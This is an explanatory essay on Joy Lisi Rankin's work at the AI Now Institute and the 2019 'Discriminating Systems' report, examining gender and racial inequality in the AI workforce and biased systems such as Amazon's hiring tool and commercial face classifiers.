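# Joy Lisi Rankin's work at the AI Now Institute on gender, race and power in AI

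## Joy Lisi Rankin, the AI Now Institute and its program on gender, race and power

Joy Lisi Rankin is a historian of computing who led a research program on gender, race and power in artificial intelligence at the AI Now Institute, then a center at New York University for the study of AI's social effects. Rankin also wrote *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018), about the students and teachers who used networked computers in the 1960s and 1970s. The program studied who gets to work in AI and whom AI systems treat badly, two subjects that researchers had mostly kept apart. Its best-known claim is from *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), which argued that the two subjects are one problem. Rankin did not co-write that report, and the sources for Rankin's own views are limited to the book, an essay, an interview and a different report on which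 Rankin was one of sixteen authors.

### How the program began

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now and were running it in 2018, when Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. Six NYU schools supported the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union was a partner, according to NYU's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. By late 2018, its researchers were studying how AI affects people's rights, how automation changes work, who is included in AI and harmed by its biases, and how safe the technology is, including in critical infrastructure. More than 1,000 people had registered for that year's public symposium.

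The program was about a year old when a protest gave AI Now a reason to talk about it. On November 1, 2018, about 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, after news that Google had paid $90 million to an executive accused of misconduct. Two weeks later, the AI Now Institute published *Outlining a New AI Research Agenda*, a preview of the program's findings. In a footnote, the institute disclosed that Whittaker, one of the program's founders, had helped organize the walkout, so she was taking part in events the program was studying. Her involvement helps explain why workplace grievances appear so close to the technical material, though it isn't an argument against the analysis.

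The preview's main example is a hiring tool at Amazon. Engineers trained it on records of the company's past hiring, and it came to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". They tried to correct it and eventually scrapped it. AI Now saw this as an exclusionary workplace reproducing itself in software, but conceded that outsiders knew little about how the tool worked, what fixes Amazon had tried, or how the tool had affected actual hiring. This concession matters because Rankin and others at the institute kept returning to the tool. The preview closed with a reading list that included an article by Rankin about Dartmouth College, which the magazine Slate had published on the day of the walkout.

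The next month, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) devoted a section of *AI Now Report 2018* to race, gender and power in AI. They reviewed a year of complaints, during which machine-learning researchers protested against harassment at their main conference, which changed its acronym from NIPS to NeurIPS, and Google dismissed a shareholder proposal to tie executives' pay to progress on diversity. Most of the section, though, is about gaps in the research. People who studied bias in AI systems had paid little attention to the makeup of the field that produced them, and nobody had reliable figures on race. Whittaker and colleagues recommended that companies go beyond the "pipeline model" of training and hiring more diverse candidates, arguing that it ignores what happens to people once they arrive.

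That same December, they also promised a dedicated report, which appeared in April 2019 as *Discriminating Systems*. West and colleagues describe it as the result of a year-long pilot study and the first stage of a longer project. They reviewed existing literature from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. The report contains no new experiment or survey, so its evidence is about as strong as the studies it reviews.

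### Bias, debiasing and intersectionality

Here, a biased AI system is one whose errors or decisions systematically harm some social groups more than others. West and colleagues mention image recognition that miscategorized Black faces and an Uber identity check that failed for transgender drivers. Whittaker and colleagues call the harm allocative when someone is denied a job or a loan, and representational when a system repeats a stereotype. Engineers have worked mostly on allocative harm, partly because they can count it.

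Technical debiasing means changing the data or the algorithm until a system meets one of several mathematical definitions of fairness. Under anti-classification, engineers remove race, gender and anything that stands in for them, such as ZIP codes. Classification parity requires equal error rates across groups, so that a lender wrongly turns down the same share of creditworthy Black and white applicants. Calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone, so that among defendants with the same score, the same proportion of each group goes on to reoffend.

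A system generally can't be calibrated and also have all its error rates equal across groups. Suppose a court's tool sorts defendants into high risk, of whom 60% reoffend, and low risk, of whom 20% do. The tool is calibrated if these percentages hold in each of two groups of 100 people. Suppose it rates 50 people as high risk in the first group and 25 in the second. In the first group, 60 people never reoffend, and the tool has rated 20 of them, or 33%, as high risk. In the second group, 70 never reoffend, and it has rated 10 of them, or about 14%, as high risk. People who never reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be rated high risk if they belong to the first group. This conflict arises whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

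Removing information can backfire too. Whittaker and colleagues cite Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who point out that women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a gender-blind score overstates women's risk of reoffending.

AI Now's deeper complaint is that a system could pass such a test and still be unjust because of how people use it. Whittaker and colleagues give the example of a program that forecasts crime accurately and that police then use to harass communities of color. This seems right, but it is a point about policing, and the metrics are still useful for what they do measure, as the same authors grant.

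An intersectional analysis looks at combinations of identities, such as Black women, rather than at race or gender alone. The word comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose 1991 article on violence against women of color is on the AI Now program's reading list, *A Playlist*. A face-recognition product can do tolerably well on women overall and still fail badly on Black women if most of the women in the test were white. West and colleagues similarly think that the usual focus on "women in tech" in employment is likely to favor white women.

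### The history Rankin brought

Rankin studied mathematics and history as an undergraduate at Dartmouth, then worked in technology and education for almost a decade before taking a doctorate in history. A 2018 profile in the directory Women Also Know History lists Michigan State University as Rankin's affiliation. Rankin's book on the history of computing grew out of irritation with existing histories, which were full of companies and the military. In an interview for the Columbia University podcast Overdue Conversations (*Joy Lisi Rankin Transcript*, 2021), Rankin recalled reading them and wondering where the students and teachers were.

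In the early 1960s, only large institutions could afford a computer. Users typically punched a program onto cards, handed them to an operator and waited, possibly for days, to find out whether the program had a mistake. Time-sharing removed the wait by switching the machine rapidly among many people's programs, while each person typed at a teletype (a typewriter with a built-in printer) connected by telephone line. Two mathematics professors, John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, pushed for such a system at Dartmouth and devised BASIC, a programming language for beginners, to go with it. Rankin credits Kurtz with comparing the arrangement to a library with open stacks, where students can wander in and browse. Undergraduates programmed the system and took most of the responsibility for maintaining it, according to the opening of the Slate article, which the college's history department posted as *Tech-Bro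 Culture Was Written in the Code* (2018).

A wide range of people had access to these early networks. The Dartmouth network began operating in 1964 and spread to schools and colleges around New England, including women's colleges. Several hundred schoolchildren in Hanover joined a computer club in the 1964–65 school year, and a 13-year-old named Julia Hawthorne programmed a game of checkers, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine recounts. In Minnesota, school districts around Minneapolis and Saint Paul ran a cooperative network, and a state consortium later set out to provide computing to every student as a public utility. The University of Illinois built PLATO, which by 1975 had about 1,000 terminals around the country and offered something close to instant messaging and Reddit threads. The federal government or the students' school districts paid for the hardware and software. Rankin argues that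 Steve Jobs and others later sold Americans, as consumers, something many had already enjoyed as a public resource, and erased the earlier history in the process.

Rankin doesn't present these networks as a lost paradise. Women on PLATO complained of harassment, and users passed around pornographic images.

The computing culture at Dartmouth became masculine, but Rankin stresses that nobody planned it, including the students. The undergraduates were all men, nearly all white and mostly affluent, and they did on the computer what they did elsewhere. They wrote at least three football games and gave one program the acronym SCALP, after the college's mascot, a caricature of a Native American. They also used the terminals to impress girlfriends at Smith and Mount Holyoke, many of whom, Rankin notes, had access to computing themselves and were just as good at it. Gillian Terzis, reviewing the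 book for The Nation in *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, highlights Rankin's observation that typing at a teletype was considered low-status clerical work for women until it became the way to use a computer and men took it up with some swagger.

Rankin has good evidence for all this at Dartmouth, drawn from newsletters, computer-center files and correspondence with former students. The argument that the network and BASIC carried the college's masculine habits with them as they spread across the country is weaker. Perhaps they did, but a programming language seems an unlikely way to spread football culture, and some of Rankin's own material suggests a different story. One of the Minnesota teachers in the book, a woman, wrote a music program in the late 1960s and refined it over years of public employment, until it became Apple's music software. Rankin also relies on the historians Nathan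 Ensmenger and Mar Hicks to explain how men took over programming as it gained prestige. Hiring tests and government personnel policy probably explain more of that change than BASIC does.

Reviewers noticed race as well as gender. Terzis highlighted Rankin's account of the ABC program, which brought disadvantaged, mostly nonwhite teenagers to Dartmouth. The computing center's newsletter covered them kindly, in a way that marked them as different from the white majority. Rankin later told Overdue Conversations that the book had not gone far enough on this subject, because it never made explicit how white this computing world was or how historically white universities came to have the money for such systems. In Public Books, Marta Figlerowicz discussed a more hopeful theme, which Bunk's *Joy Lisi Rankin* page summarizes as the idea that people's ethics shape networks at least as much as networks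 shape people.

### Rankin's work at AI Now

The earliest dated evidence of Rankin's membership in the institute is her byline on the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), the institute's annual review, which was published in December and has sixteen authors. Two of its twelve recommendations bear on the program. The third calls for structural changes in the AI industry to deal with racism, misogyny and lack of diversity, including openness about pay, hiring and harassment, and better treatment of the contract workers who make up a second tier of the workforce. The fourth calls for research on bias to move past technical fixes and examine the politics and consequences of AI, with help from fields such as disability studies. West and colleagues had made much the same requests in the separate April report. Because all sixteen authors signed the whole review, no passage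 in it can be attributed to Rankin alone.

In March 2020 the AI Now Institute announced that Rankin, its "Research Lead", had spoken at UN Women's "Counted and Visible" conference. The one-sentence announcement lists her topics as bias, algorithmic technologies and surveillance, but does not include what she argued.

It is less clear when Rankin left. An author's note from January 2021 in People of Color in Tech's *Whitewashing Tech* (2021) still lists Rankin as research lead. The Columbia podcast, released in April 2022, introduced Rankin as a member of AI Now, but it was probably recorded much earlier, because the conversation is full of the pandemic, the election and the protests of 2020. Penguin Random House's *Joy Lisi Rankin* page says that Rankin "leads" the program, but it is undated and therefore weak evidence. The most recent dated description, in the podcast Computing Up's *Computing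 Then And Now with Joy Lisi Rankin* (2025), recorded in April 2024, calls Rankin an author, historian and academic and names no employer. The sources place Rankin at AI Now from December 2019 at the latest until at least January 2021.

Rankin set out her aims for the program most fully in an October 2020 essay, "Whitewashing tech". It opens with Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician who led a project of nearly 450 people in the 1930s to compute tables for government and science, and whose male supervisor got the credit. Rankin then describes five kinds of erasure. First, women, Black people and others lose credit for their work. Second, employers and colleagues value the work less because of who does it, as with the Navajo women who made semiconductors for Fairchild and whose skill passed for a feminine "labor of love". Third, men push these groups out as a field gains prestige, as when the British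 civil service replaced its trained women programmers with unqualified men. Fourth, employers select for masculine traits. Fifth, people describe these groups as consumers of technology when they are its makers. When Kemeny dedicated Dartmouth's computing center in 1966, he imagined housewives planning balanced menus on home terminals, although Janet Price, Diane Hills and Dianne Mather were already writing application programs for the network.

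Some of this history is imprecise. Rankin notes that women's share of American computer science degrees fell from nearly 40% in the mid-1980s to 15% by 2010, then lists the return of Second World War veterans among the forces that pushed women out of computing. The veterans' return may explain why women left the field in the 1940s, but it can't explain the decline in the 1990s.

The connection to AI is strongest in Rankin's account of hiring for masculine traits. In the 1960s, companies looked for good programmers using personality profiles based on the programmers they already had. Those men seemed uninterested in people, so a lack of interest in people became a qualification. Amazon's engineers did something very similar half a century later when they trained a model on past hires. This history shows how bias can enter a hiring system when an employer mistakes a description of its current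 staff for a description of talent. The other kinds of erasure are injustices to workers, but linking them to a biased system takes further argument. Rankin gives a general version of that argument in the interview, saying that AI depends on data, that data always has a history, and that people have never classified and collected it neutrally.

Rankin wanted the program to act on this as well as study it. The essay names Ella Baker and Septima Clark, civil rights organizers who treated community education as the basis of political change, as models for teaching people about power in AI. Rankin also objects that Google counts multiracial employees once in each racial category, which inflates its diversity figures. Rankin thinks most corporate diversity schemes are wrong to focus on the path to the job, because women and Black people have been doing the work all along and the problem is how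 the companies treat them.

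## Why AI workplaces stay unequal, according to the 2019 report

West and colleagues describe a "diversity crisis" in AI, meaning that women, Black and Latino people and gender minorities make up a low share of the people who build it. They blame how companies recruit, pay and treat people, and they think talk of a shortage of qualified candidates is mostly an excuse. They have decent evidence of bad treatment but are less convincing about the shortage, which seems to be real and large for women.

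### The figures and their problems

West and colleagues collected no data of their own, so their figures come from many sources and measure different things. Women were 18% of authors at 21 leading AI conferences and under 20% of AI professors. According to the companies' websites, they made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

Black workers made up 2.5% of staff at Google and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft. These figures cover whole companies, so the share on AI teams could be quite different. The closest figure for AI comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer-vision researcher and co-founder of Black in AI, who recalled counting six Black people among 8,500 attendees at the 2016 NeurIPS conference. Nobody had published figures on transgender workers.

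West and colleagues distrust company data, with good reason. Apple, Facebook and Google published their first diversity reports only in 2014, after technology firms had spent years fighting reporters and the Department of Labor over the numbers. A company writing its own report can choose how to define a role or a racial group. It has less freedom on the EEO-1, a federal form on which large American employers report the race and sex of their staff by job category. But companies rarely publish their EEO-1 forms.

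In one pay analysis, Google found no significant difference between men's and women's pay, but it included only job categories with at least 30 employees and at least five men and five women. That left out 11% of staff, including everyone above vice president, where pay is highest and most of the people are men.

West and colleagues also doubt a higher estimate from the World Economic Forum, which in 2018 put women at 22% of the AI workforce. The Forum used LinkedIn profiles that listed AI skills, so its figure is right only if LinkedIn's members resemble the whole AI workforce and describe their skills accurately. The method also infers gender from first names, which leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman and is unreliable for names in languages other than English. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that 22% is too high, and it would be too low if women were less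 likely than men to list their AI skills.

### The case against the pipeline explanation

According to the pipeline explanation, companies employ few women and minorities because schools and universities produce too few qualified candidates. Facebook's chief diversity officer gave a version of this explanation in 2016, writing that representation would ultimately depend on more people learning the necessary skills in public education.

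The research behind this view consists mostly of surveys of students about why women avoid computer science or drop out, and the findings are fairly consistent. Many students picture a computer scientist as an asocial male geek, and students who feel they don't fit are more likely to leave. Boys have easier access to computers at home and at school, so they arrive at university with more programming experience, and the women feel constantly behind. At Carnegie Mellon University, many women began the degree confident and lost that confidence over the first two years, even when their grades didn't justify it.

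West and colleagues accept that this work is useful but list its weaknesses. Samples are often small and come from a single university, where the person asking the questions may also be a professor. The students report on themselves, and most of them are white. Few researchers look at race and gender together. West and colleagues' bigger complaint is that the researchers study students and recommend changes to university departments, so a company can cite the results without changing itself.

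According to the 2019 report, the overlooked causes of inequality arise when people apply for jobs and after they get them. Wynn and Correll studied tech companies' recruiting sessions at a West Coast university and found that the presenters were overwhelmingly men. Female engineers, when present, rarely spoke or spoke only about company culture. Women often participated more in sessions that were more gender-neutral. Latina software developers earned as much as 20% less a year than white men. Microsoft investigated more than 100 complaints of gender discrimination and concluded that one was "founded". Almost half of the women who go into technology eventually leave, more than double the rate for men. At Google, Black workers had the highest attrition of any racial group.

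The evidence is weaker for "underleveling", which means hiring women and people of color into grades below their skills. West and colleagues cite an analysis of 177 tech companies, nearly a third of which had no executives who were women of color. This suggests that few women of color become executives, but it doesn't show whether they were hired into the wrong grade.

The report's best argument against blaming a shortage of candidates is a comparison between employers. Ninety-one large Silicon Valley companies hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial people than Facebook did in 2016. These companies recruited from roughly the same pool, so Facebook could presumably have done better. But one company can improve its percentages by hiring people another company would have hired, which doesn't make the pool any bigger.

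West and colleagues also argue that decades of attention to the pipeline have produced no real progress. Yet they report that 32 leading tech companies gave about $500 million to philanthropy in 2017, of which only 5% went to correcting the industry's gender imbalance and $335,000 to outreach for women and girls of color. This makes the companies look insincere, since they blame the schools and barely help. But it also means the lack of progress is weak evidence of what would happen if they tried harder.

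Both sides can use Carnegie Mellon as an example. The university stopped requiring computer science applicants to have programming experience and looked for leadership experience instead. The number of women enrolling rose dramatically, with no drop in grades or standardized test scores. The old requirement had partly selected for applicants who'd had a computer to practice on, and boys were more likely to have had one. The university had therefore caused some of its own shortage of women, and it fixed this by changing the requirement, without trying to make women more confident.

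That supports West and colleagues' view that institutions are at fault. But the institution was a university, and the change worked by getting more women into the degree, which is what someone who blames the pipeline would recommend. Some of these women might otherwise have studied computer science elsewhere, in which case the national total rose by less than Carnegie Mellon's did.

### How large the shortage is

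One can test the pipeline explanation by comparing a group's share of computing degrees with its share of technical jobs. If companies hire fairly from the pool and retain everyone equally well, the two should be about the same. West and colleagues report that women were 18% of computer science majors in the United States in 2015, down from a high of 37% in 1984. That share was 32 percentage points short of an even split. Women's share of AI research staff was 35 points short at Facebook, where they made up 15%, and 40 points short at Google, where they made up 10%.

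Attrition could account for much of the rest. Suppose 100 people enter the field, 18 of them women, and half of the women and a quarter of the men eventually leave. That leaves 9 women and about 62 men, so women make up about 13% of those who remain.

This is a rough test, because AI researchers often have doctorates and many of them studied abroad. The older ones also graduated when women's share of degrees was higher, which makes the companies look somewhat worse than the comparison suggests. The test can't settle anything about race, because West and colleagues give no figure for Black students' share of computing degrees, and Google's 2.5% includes everyone from engineers to office staff. Even the official EEO-1 forms would be imprecise, because they have only ten broad job categories, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S.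 Workers*. AI researchers would be counted with other professionals.

Other work also suggests that the gap for women starts early. Stephen Ceci, Donna Ginther, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams reviewed research on women in academic science in 2014 and traced much of the gap in mathematical fields to the years before university. The University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* covers British doctoral theses from 2000 to 2020. Men outnumbered women throughout, and the gap in numbers widened more in AI than in other sciences. That gap would widen in any growing field even if women's share stayed the same, so this doesn't prove that their share fell. But it suggests that employers looking for people with AI doctorates had far more men to choose from.

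Companies may still share the blame, because students may hear what the jobs are like. After the Google walkout, one employee told a reporter that encouraging girls and boys to enter tech felt like leading them to slaughter. If enough students hear this, bad workplaces reduce the number of degrees, and the test above counts that as a pipeline problem even though employers caused it. This probably happens to some extent, but most 17-year-olds choosing a degree don't know much about how Google handles complaints, and the difference in access to computers starts long before that age.

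### James Damore and cognitive diversity

James Damore, a software engineer at Google, argued instead in a July 2017 internal memo that men and women differ in their preferences and abilities partly for biological reasons, and that this may help explain the gender gap in tech. He also argued that policies aimed at equal representation are unfair and bad for business. Google fired him. He complained to the National Labor Relations Board without success, and his lawsuit alleging discrimination against conservative white men went to arbitration. Some of his supporters drew on the pipeline explanation, reasoning that if qualified women are scarce, a company that insists on hiring more of them must discriminate against qualified men.

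West and colleagues respond to the biological claim mostly by placing it in a tradition of biological determinism, the idea that social inequalities reflect inborn differences, which people have used to defend white and male supremacy. This history is a reason to be suspicious of Damore's argument, but it doesn't refute it. The report contains stronger evidence elsewhere. Women's share of American computer science majors halved in about thirty years, which is far too fast for a biological change. In Malaysia, women are half of all computer science students, and students there consider the field suitable for women because the work is indoors in an office. Damore could accept both facts, since he claimed only that biology was part of the explanation, but they make it hard to believe that biology is a big part.

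Damore also wanted Google to value "cognitive diversity", meaning differences in how people think. Some people in the industry would consider this in addition to race and gender, and others would consider it instead of them. The critic Bärí Williams pointed out that on the second view a dozen white men could be a diverse team. West and colleagues object that this treats all differences as equal and ignores which groups employers have kept out. They're right that cognitive diversity is no substitute for fair hiring, but that doesn't mean varied thinking is useless to a team. Regina Dugan, then a vice president at Facebook, defended both kinds of diversity, arguing that they go together.

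### What the report asked for

Eight of the twelve recommendations are about workplaces. West and colleagues want AI companies, and in the last case universities, to:

1. Publish pay for every role, including bonuses and equity, by race and gender.
2. End unequal pay and opportunity, and set goals for pay and benefits that include contractors, temps and vendors.
3. Publish the number and types of harassment and discrimination claims, and what they did about them.
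4. Recruit beyond elite universities, focus more fairly on under-represented groups, and give contract workers more ways into permanent jobs.
5. Be open about how they grade, pay and promote the people they hire.
6. Put more people from under-represented groups into senior leadership.
7. Tie executives' incentives to hiring and keeping people from these groups.
8. Make AI departments, conference committees and other academic research settings more diverse.

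The requests for disclosure are the easiest to defend because missing data so often weakens the argument. Openness about grading could help establish whether underleveling is common. Tying executives' pay to diversity is riskier, since an executive can meet a hiring target and still run a miserable department, though also counting retention should help. Companies that did all of this would probably keep more of the women they hire, but it would do less about the 18%.

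### The numbers in 2025 and 2026

Women are still a minority in AI, and it is hard to say whether their share has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China, and found almost no change in women's share since 2010 in nearly every country. In 2025 women were about 28% of this group in the United States, 32% in Saudi Arabia and 17.5% in Japan. The 28% does not show a ten-point gain over women's 18% share of conference authors from 2019, because Stanford HAI counts a much wider group.

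LinkedIn's numbers are more encouraging. Women's share of the people listing AI skills on the site rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, though some of the rise may come from changes in who lists them. Most other recent figures also come from LinkedIn, so the doubts about the old 22% estimate apply to them too. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (Baller and Baird, 2025) still relies on LinkedIn, where Matthew Baird is a researcher.

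In LinkedIn's 2026 data, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). They were 26% of directors of AI, 20% of heads of AI and 18% of "members of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI labs (Fortune, 2026). This last group is probably the closest to the research staff that West and colleagues counted. UN Women's worldwide figure is similar, with women holding 16% of AI research roles, though they make up 30% of AI professionals generally (The Hitavada, *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women*, 2026). Even if women have made progress in AI since 2019, little of it seems to have been in research roles.

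New AI hires are still mostly men. Women were 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other jobs, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). That 26% is higher than women's 18% share of computer science majors in 2015, but the figures are ten years apart and AI roles may draw on other degrees.

After adjusting for country, type of role and other factors, LinkedIn found that women's share of staff was about five percentage points lower at AI companies than at other firms, according to The Persistent. The pipeline explanation does not easily account for this gap, because both groups of companies hire from the same labor market. AI companies might require narrower qualifications, but they might also be worse places for women to work.

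Company data is getting scarcer. HR Brew (2025) reported that dozens of companies have cut back diversity programs, deleted old diversity reports or dissolved whole teams. Abi Adamson, founder of the Culture Partnership, told the outlet that companies can't fix workplace problems they don't measure.

In February 2025, Google told employees that it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for representation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025). Its parent company, Alphabet, also cut a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion from its annual report. Fortune (2025) connected the change in goals to an executive order pressing government contractors to drop diversity programs. In January 2025, Meta had ended its diversity programs in training, hiring and choosing suppliers, and Amazon was phasing out older ones, according to Marketing-Interactive.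 Google and Meta had already shrunk their diversity teams in 2023, according to ESG Dive.

Microsoft published no diversity report in 2025. Its 2024 report had 44 pages and included pay comparisons between groups and data on who was leaving, according to Turner's *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*. This was some of the information West and colleagues had most wanted. Microsoft now plans to cover the subject in videos and articles instead.

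The EEO-1 may also be discontinued. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that collects it, voted 2–1 for a proposal to end the requirement after 60 years. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the form may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The proposal needs final approval after a comment period that ended on August 24. At a hearing that month, most speakers opposed it, including the researcher Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, who has used the data in dozens of articles (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*). Losing the form would probably hurt research on race most, since the LinkedIn figures above cover only gender.

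## How unequal workplaces are said to produce biased systems

West and colleagues argue that discriminatory workplaces produce discriminatory tools, which then reinforce the workplaces in a feedback loop. They have decent evidence for some parts of the loop but very little that the full loop occurs. In the best-documented cases, the fault came from skewed data or a badly chosen target, and a more diverse team would only sometimes have prevented it.

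### The steps of the loop

West and colleagues never set the loop out as a sequence, but their examples suggest six steps:

1. A small group of mostly white, affluent men decides which systems to build.
2. They train the systems on data that leaves out other groups or records past discrimination against them.
3. They sort people into categories that suit the company.
4. They choose a measure of success that hides failures on some groups.
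5. They don't test the system on people unlike themselves.
6. The finished systems steer jobs and status away from the excluded groups, so the same people build the next systems.

"Discriminating Systems" reports that a handful of companies and elite university labs develop almost all large AI systems, and that biased systems harm the same people these places exclude. This shows that exclusion and biased systems occur together, but not that one causes the other. Racism and sexism in the wider society could cause both, in which case fixing the workplaces might do little to reduce bias in the systems.

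AI Now has better evidence that bad data causes bad systems than that unequal workplaces do. An AI Now paper on software that predicts crime found that racially biased policing had produced much of the data. But the police caused that fault, and a diverse team of engineers using the same records would have had the same problem.

The clearest example involving categories is Facebook, which let users choose among 58 genders. The researcher Rena Bivens found that its database reduced them to male, female and other. West and colleagues think Facebook wanted categories it could sell to advertisers. If so, its business model explains the three categories better than the makeup of its staff.

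A study of Facebook's advertising offers the best evidence that AI systems affect who gets which jobs. Given the same target audience, Facebook's software showed ads for lumber jobs disproportionately to white men, for supermarket cashier jobs to women and for taxi-driving jobs to Black users, although the advertisers hadn't intended this. None of these jobs were in AI, though, and demonstrating a feedback loop would require evidence that a biased system changed who builds AI.

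### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool comes closest to showing an unequal workplace producing a biased system, because the company's past applicants and staff could have shaped a system that would then choose its future staff. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported on the tool for Reuters, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with the project.

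Amazon began building the tool in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The tool scored applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as knowing a programming language, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, like "executed" and "captured". They also penalized the word "women's" and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

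Amazon realized by 2015 that the scores weren't gender-neutral and edited the models to ignore those terms. But it could not be sure that the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, such as through verbs like "executed", which nobody would think to ban. Maria De-Arteaga and Myra Cheng later studied this kind of remaining bias, which they call social norm bias. Even after engineers adjust a hiring algorithm for gender, it may still prefer people who fit masculine stereotypes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023).

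West and colleagues say the tool compared applicants with Amazon's previous hires. Dastin describes the training data as résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The difference affects what we can conclude from the tool. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company fairly hires 10% of each, so 90 men and 10 women. Thirty of the women's résumés contain the word "women's", and three of those 30 women get jobs. A model that predicts who gets hired would not learn to penalize the word, because the women who use it are hired at the same 10% rate as everyone else. It would learn the penalty only if the company had hired these women at a lower rate. But a model that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past hires would count the word against an applicant, because only three of the 100 successful résumés contain it.

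Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, assumes the tool looked for resemblance, and thinks such a tool is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. If that's right, having mostly male applicants was enough to cause the tool's bias, even if Amazon's recruiters had always been fair. West and colleagues go further and say that discrimination was built into Amazon's past hiring, which may be true, but the tool's bias isn't proof of it.

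With more women, the Edinburgh team might have caught the problem sooner, but the engineers caught it within about a year anyway, and the old résumés would have been the same. It would have made a bigger difference if more women had applied to Amazon and worked there over the previous decade, because that would have changed the data. The case supports the idea that an unequal industry produces biased tools, but the cause was the industry's history more than the engineers' attitudes.

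Nobody has shown that the tool changed who got a job, which is the last step of the loop. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon shut it down when the results looked almost random. This weakens West and colleagues' reading of the project's failure as a sign that a purely technical fix couldn't remove the bias.

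### Face datasets and *Gender Shades*

Researchers have used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, as a standard test of face recognition. West and colleagues cite an estimate by Hu Han and Anil Jain that only 7% of the images show Black people. The photographs came from news media of the early 2000s, which mostly featured famous or powerful white men.

Engineers who test a system on such a collection can miss a serious fault. Suppose a system gets only 75% of Black faces right but 99% of other faces. Its overall score would still be 0.93 × 99% + 0.07 × 75%, or about 97.3%. One research team reported 97.35% on this collection without giving separate figures by race or gender. Their system may have worked equally well for everyone, but the overall score doesn't show whether it did.

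Any team collecting news photographs in those years would have ended up with similar proportions. A more diverse team might have noticed the imbalance sooner, but people of any background can count faces. The collection's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, now carries a warning that many groups are not well represented. Researchers can fix this sort of problem once they decide to. *FairFace* (2019), for example, offers 108,501 images from Flickr, chosen to balance seven racial groups.

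Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested whether commercial products had the kind of fault that an overall score hides. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in parliament and the range of skin color. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The products got these shares wrong:

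| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The results support intersectional testing. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, roughly half its error rate for darker-skinned women. Photo quality doesn't explain the gap. When Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

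The usual explanation is that the companies trained their products on too few images of dark-skinned women. This is likely, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two face collections that Buolamwini and Gebru checked. But the companies didn't disclose their training data, so this remains an inference.

Face++ is relevant to the argument about diversity because its staff in China were presumably quite different from IBM's, yet the two products failed on almost the same share of darker women. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tend to work better on their own populations. Where developers live therefore seems to matter, though probably because of the photographs they have at hand.

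The strongest point here in favor of diverse teams is that two Black women, Buolamwini and Gebru, ran the test. They looked for a failure that three companies had either missed or not disclosed, and their backgrounds probably helped them think of it. Any company can now test by skin color and gender, whoever works there.

### The health-care algorithm

West and colleagues cite an early version of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Researchers can rarely see inside commercial software, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for a program with dedicated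 nurses and extra appointments, and referred those in the top 45% to their doctors to consider for it.

The developer trained the algorithm to predict patients' medical costs in order to find those with the greatest health needs. Costs are easy to measure, and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients' costs are lower because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, many Black patients have good reason to distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them worse.

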